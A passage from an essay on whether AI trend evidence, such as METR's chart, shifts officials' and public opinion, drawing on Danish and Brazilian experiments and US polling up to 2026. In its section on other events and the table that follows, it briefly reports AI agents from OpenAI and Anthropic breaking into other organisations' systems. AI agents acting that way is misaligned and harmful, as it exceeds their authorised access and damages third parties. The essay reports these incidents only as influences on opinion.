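*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) found a much less encouraging pattern. In November 2014, the researchers invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. The councillors first said how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that private providers could run many public activities better and more cheaply. Danish politicians argue about this constantly, and councillors decide which services to contract out.

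Later in the survey, the councillors saw invented performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and said which one performed better. The figures took some effort to interpret, but only one answer was right. For example, one school might have 120 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied parents, and another 60 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied. The first school has more satisfied parents, but the second has a higher share, 86% against 75%.

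Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled only as A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private. Councillors tended to misread the figures when the right answer conflicted with their views on public services. In a further experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied the amount of evidence while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. More evidence increased the influence of prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to reduce that influence. They repeated the experiments with 1,006 Danish citizens two years later and found largely similar results.

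The councillors had to read a table, not revise a belief about the world. Someone who finds the figures hard to work out may fall back on what they already think, and extra figures give them more to work out. So the councillors didn't necessarily see the right answer and reject it. Still, their attitudes affected how they read the table, when attitudes should have been irrelevant.

The experiments also took only a few minutes. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible while denying clear facts for years. This is their belief rather than a finding. If they are right, a chart that METR updates for several years could have an effect that doesn't show up after a single viewing.

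### Why Brazil and Denmark differ, and where AI falls

The Brazilian and Danish experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Brazil, reminder letters | Denmark, public and private suppliers | AI trend data |
|---|---|---|---|
| How contested the issue was | Little | Heavily | Little for the pace of progress, more for regulation |
| Who supplied the evidence | A trusted association of municipalities, with university researchers | University researchers, using invented figures | METR, AI companies and government bodies |
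| Whether a cheap action was available | Yes, sending a letter | The task involved no action | Some cheap steps exist, but the data don't recommend any |
| What officials did | Held more accurate beliefs, and more of them sent letters | Misread figures that contradicted their attitudes | Not tested |

The explanation with the most direct support is how politically contested the issue was. In the Danish experiment, some councillors saw neutral labels and others saw political ones. The same university supplied the figures in both cases, so its reputation can't explain why the labels mattered. The Brazilian experiment was about reminder letters, and few mayors' political identities are likely to have depended on whether those work.

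AI progress is somewhere between these cases. No US party is committed to a view on whether task lengths double every seven months, but members of Congress had already split over AI regulation along familiar party lines by 2025. Surveys of officials' views on AI would be a better guide to how deep that split goes. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) write that early US policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, but they also examine what triggered partisan conflict.

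If the Danish result applies to AI charts, the same chart could have different effects depending on the context. An official who opposes AI regulation might read it accurately in a report on productivity but look for faults in it when it appears in a brief for a new licensing law. Adding five more charts to the brief might not help. METR's chart also takes effort to interpret, as the Danish figures did, so an official could easily choose the reading that suits them.

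The source of the evidence could matter too, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might have reacted differently to evidence from a local think tank or newspaper. The Brazilian association worked for the mayors and had no obvious interest in whether they sent letters. METR doesn't sell AI models, which should help its credibility. But it depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

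Officials are more likely to see the METR series in a report from the White House or the Federal Reserve than on METR's website. The White House's name might raise a Republican's trust in the figures and lower a Democrat's. Either might also believe the figures more readily if an association of legislators presented them, as the association of municipalities presented evidence in Brazil. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) shows policymakers pairs of programmes with different sample sizes, research methods and costs, and asks which they would recommend. Researchers could test whether the source matters by adapting this design to vary the name of the organisation on an AI chart.

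Having a cheap action available probably matters more for changing policy than for changing beliefs. The Brazilian officials also changed their estimates for early childhood programmes, which cost far more than letters, so they didn't need a cheap action to learn from the evidence. Those whose estimates rose were willing to pay more for advice on running such a programme, but Hjort and colleagues didn't measure whether any municipality started one.

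Cities often don't act on evidence, even when it comes from their own trials and acting on it is cheap. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities had worked with a national team to test small changes to how they communicate with residents, such as a new version of a letter or email. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, or about 20 of the 73.

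The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that the cities adopted 25% of the changes that had appeared to make things worse. But with so few trials, the study could miss even a large effect. If half the trials had strong results and half had weak ones, it would usually detect only a difference in adoption of about 29 percentage points or more.

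Cities were more likely to keep a trial's changes to a message they already sent than to adopt a new message, and no other factor predicted adoption as well. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they think the main obstacle was organisational inertia rather than money. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to lead to adoption more often than it did.

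The evidence on reminder letters and city emails is about the action itself. A trial of a letter, for example, shows what happens when a city sends it. AI trend data such as the METR chart don't show what effect any AI policy would have, and for most AI policies there are no trials to consult.

A fast trend supports some easy steps, such as asking an agency for an update every six months or setting an early date to review a rule. The experience of the US cities suggests that officials are most likely to take such steps where a routine already exists. The Federal Reserve's staff, for example, could add METR's values to a set of tables on investment and adoption. Adding a row to a table takes much less effort than creating a new office, so it is also much weaker evidence of what officials believe.

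## Whether opinion moved as the charts spread

If AI trend charts have changed many people's minds, opinion polls from before and after the charts spread might show it. METR published its chart in March 2025, and the general press began covering it in early 2026. Polls are comparable only when they repeat a question word for word, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare.

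Question wording can change poll answers a great deal. Three polls from September 2026 asked Americans about slowing AI down. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted a pause. In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 77% wanted companies either to slow down or to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. But where Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, only 9% of people chose the positive one. A trend built from different pollsters' results can therefore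 show a rise or fall in opinion that never happened.

### The same questions over time

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. Gallup has repeated a question since 2023 and published the latest results in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). YouGov (2025, 2026) asked about AI's effects on society, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about daily life.

Two research teams surveyed people before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report on the AI, Morality and Sentience survey of American adults. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed just over 500 elected officials in each of two years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a panel that answered the same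 questions twice in 2026.

| Type of opinion | Source | Answer counted | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Pew Research Center | "More concerned than excited" about increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021, different wording), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Jul–Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (Jun 2025), 52% (Jun 2026) |
| Concern | Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
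| Concern | YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (Jun 2025), 46% (Mar–Apr 2026) |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Concern | Hatz and colleagues, officials | AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% (2022), 55% (2023) |
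| Expected dates | Anthis and colleagues | When sentient AI will arrive | Sooner in 2023 than in 2021; median of five years in 2023 |
| Salience (attention to AI) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% (Feb–Mar 2026), 76% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Policy preference | Hatz and colleagues, officials | The government should regulate AI | 56% (2022), 74% (2023) |
| Policy preference | Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026), 68% (Jun–Jul 2026) |

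### Changes before the chart, and after

The biggest change in Pew's series, a 14-point rise in concern, was over by August 2023, 19 months before METR published anything about time horizons. Since then, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%, while the longest horizon on METR's chart has grown from minutes to many hours. But according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of a Pew analysis, concern among Republicans fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 while concern among Democrats rose.

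Both waves of the officials' survey also came before the chart. Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues don't appear to have published a later wave, so the best repeated survey of officials can't show whether trend charts changed their views. The AI, Morality and Sentience results, in which people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, can't show this for the public either. That survey is also the only one of these series with expected dates, but they are for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences, which METR doesn't measure.

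The other three series rose after March 2025, but the rise in YouGov's series fits poorly with the timing of the chart's press coverage. The share of people expecting AI to have negative effects on society had already risen six points between December 2024 and March 2025. It reached 47% by the end of June, when the chart was circulating mainly among people who follow AI closely, and was about the same in early April 2026, after the first wave of general press coverage. YouGov's figures have a nine-month gap between those dates, so the share could have fallen and risen again.

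Gallup's eight-point rise and Quinnipiac's 11-point rise cover longer periods, which include both the spring of 2025 and the press coverage. If those answers moved when YouGov's did, most of the change came before newspapers printed the chart. Gallup's 2026 figure also only returned to about its 2023 level.

In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 people surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The share fell to 36% by December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and was back up to 43% in June 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. This split may have come from political leaders or from differences in what the two groups read, including how many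 of them saw the chart.

People can also believe that AI is dangerous without thinking about it much. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If a chart made people think about AI more often, the questions about concern could miss that change.

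### What people think AI can do

Most of these questions are about whether AI is good or bad, while the METR chart is about what AI can do and how fast that is changing. Gallup asked about AI's abilities in 2023 and 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points. The share fell by six points for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. These changes are small for a three-year period, though METR's chart covers none of these tasks.

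YouGov's spring 2026 survey is closer to what the chart measures because it asked about creating software. About 54% of respondents thought AI was already at least as good as professionals, and 55% thought it would be in a decade. The share who rated AI better than professionals was 34% for now and 37% for a decade later. Someone who believed METR's trend would expect a much larger improvement, and most respondents had room to go higher, since only 12% had already chosen the top answer, "much better than people". Some may have repeated their answers because the lists were long. There is no earlier wave to compare with, but the answers suggest that the trend had not reached most of the public.

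People can notice past progress in AI without expecting more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

### Other things that happened

Several other developments could explain the changes in opinion. The most dramatic came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

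| Possible cause | When | Nearest readings of the same question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT | November 2022 | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited in December 2022, 52% by August 2023 |
| An open letter called for a six-month pause on advanced AI | March 2023 | Falls between the same two Pew readings |
| More people used chatbots | Gradual; about half of adults by February 2026 | None isolates it |
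| News about AI and jobs | Gradual | Pew: 64% expected fewer jobs in August 2024, 71% in June 2026 |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026; disclosed on 16 July | YouGov: 71% said AI was moving too fast in May, 63% in late July |
| Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations | 30 July 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos has an August reading of 36% negative, but no July one |
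| Leaders of AI companies called for slower development | From 12 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% saw a negative impact in August, 39% in September |

Pew interviewed people two weeks after ChatGPT's release and found almost no more concern than a year earlier. The 2023 rise, usually attributed to ChatGPT, came in the following months, when people were trying the chatbot, reading about it and hearing warnings from scientists. Similarly, Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences on officials in that period.

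Using AI may make people less worried. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other differences, but people who dislike AI may avoid using it. If using AI reassures people, the spread of AI use could have cancelled out the effect of alarming news. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults were using chatbots daily.

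News about AI and jobs did not all come out at once, but Gallup's figures suggest that it matters most to people starting their careers. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. The share of workers concerned about losing their own work to AI hardly changed in YouGov's polls, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026.

### Polls around the summer of 2026

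The events of summer 2026 are a useful test because they were sudden and heavily covered in the news. Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June, two weeks before the attack, so its next survey will have a baseline that the attack did not affect.

In May, 71% of people who gave an opinion thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), and the share was the same on 25–27 July, days after news of the attack broke (YouGov, 2026). Among all respondents, the share fell from 71% to 63%, but this probably doesn't mean that the attack made people less worried about the pace of AI. The answers add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, presumably because more people could say they weren't sure.

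Quinnipiac's polls on AI in daily life span both the attack and the calls to slow down. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. Reuters/Ipsos found a three-point rise in negative views between August and September, when 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Each poll surveyed about 1,300 people, so a difference of up to four points could easily be chance.

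The events may have had effects that these comparisons don't capture. Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but it published no earlier figure for that question, so we can't tell whether that concern grew. Still, if news that most people followed barely changed the general measures, a chart that far fewer people have seen would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to change them noticeably.

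Suppose 5% of American adults saw the METR chart in spring 2026, and it gave one in five of them a negative view they hadn't held before. That would be a strong effect for a graph, but the national share with a negative view would rise by only one point. To detect a one-point change reliably, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each poll. Most of the polls discussed here had between 1,000 and 3,500.

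### Why better timing wouldn't be enough

More frequent polls would help only a little in separating the chart's effect on opinion from other influences, because the chart and those influences have a common cause. The line on METR's chart rises when companies release better models, which are also more useful at work, more threatening to some jobs and more capable of breaking into computer systems. Public worry could therefore rise in step with the chart even if nobody outside the industry had seen it.

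The chart could also affect people indirectly. If it persuaded an AI company's chief executive to call for a slowdown, and the call worried the public, part of the public's reaction would be due to the chart. An analyst who removed the effect of the executive's statement would remove that part of the chart's effect too. Someone who had never seen the chart might have changed their mind because of it, and asking them what they had read would not reveal this.

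### What other data could show

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they have seen an AI trend chart. The closest questions are broader, such as Reuters/Ipsos's about slowdown news and Annenberg's about how much people have heard about AI.

A pollster could show people the METR chart without its title and ask whether they had seen it before. Some would say yes by mistake, so the pollster should also show a similar chart that had never been published and count how many people claimed to recognise it. But people who have seen the METR chart probably follow AI more closely than others, and may have had different opinions before they saw it.

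Interviewing the same people twice deals with part of that problem, because researchers can compare how much each person changed. The Annenberg panel is the best existing example. Its first interviews ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026, and its second from 16 June to 19 July. The New York Times profile of METR, the Odd Lots podcast and METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview all came out between the two rounds. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points (95% interval from −5.1 to +2.3). Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12.5 points, so the survey could detect people changing their minds about an AI issue within four months.

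Because Annenberg didn't ask who had seen the chart, we can't compare those people with the rest. Even if it had asked, the panel would be small for this comparison. If 5% of its members had seen the chart between interviews, that would be 62 people. With a group that size, and a correlation of 0.64 between respondents' answers about AI's impact in the two interviews, the panel would usually detect a difference in how much the two groups changed only if it was about 0.31 standard deviations or more. Such a difference also might not be due to the chart, because someone who starts reading about AI in those months may both see the chart and become more worried for other reasons.

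Accidental differences in exposure would give stronger evidence. For example, The Star reprinted the New York Times profile, and other newspapers with access to it presumably did not. If editors decided mainly on whether they had space that day, researchers could compare the views of regular readers of newspapers that did and did not reprint it, before and after it ran. They would need to check that the two groups' views had been changing in similar ways beforehand, and that the newspapers had run similar amounts of other AI news.
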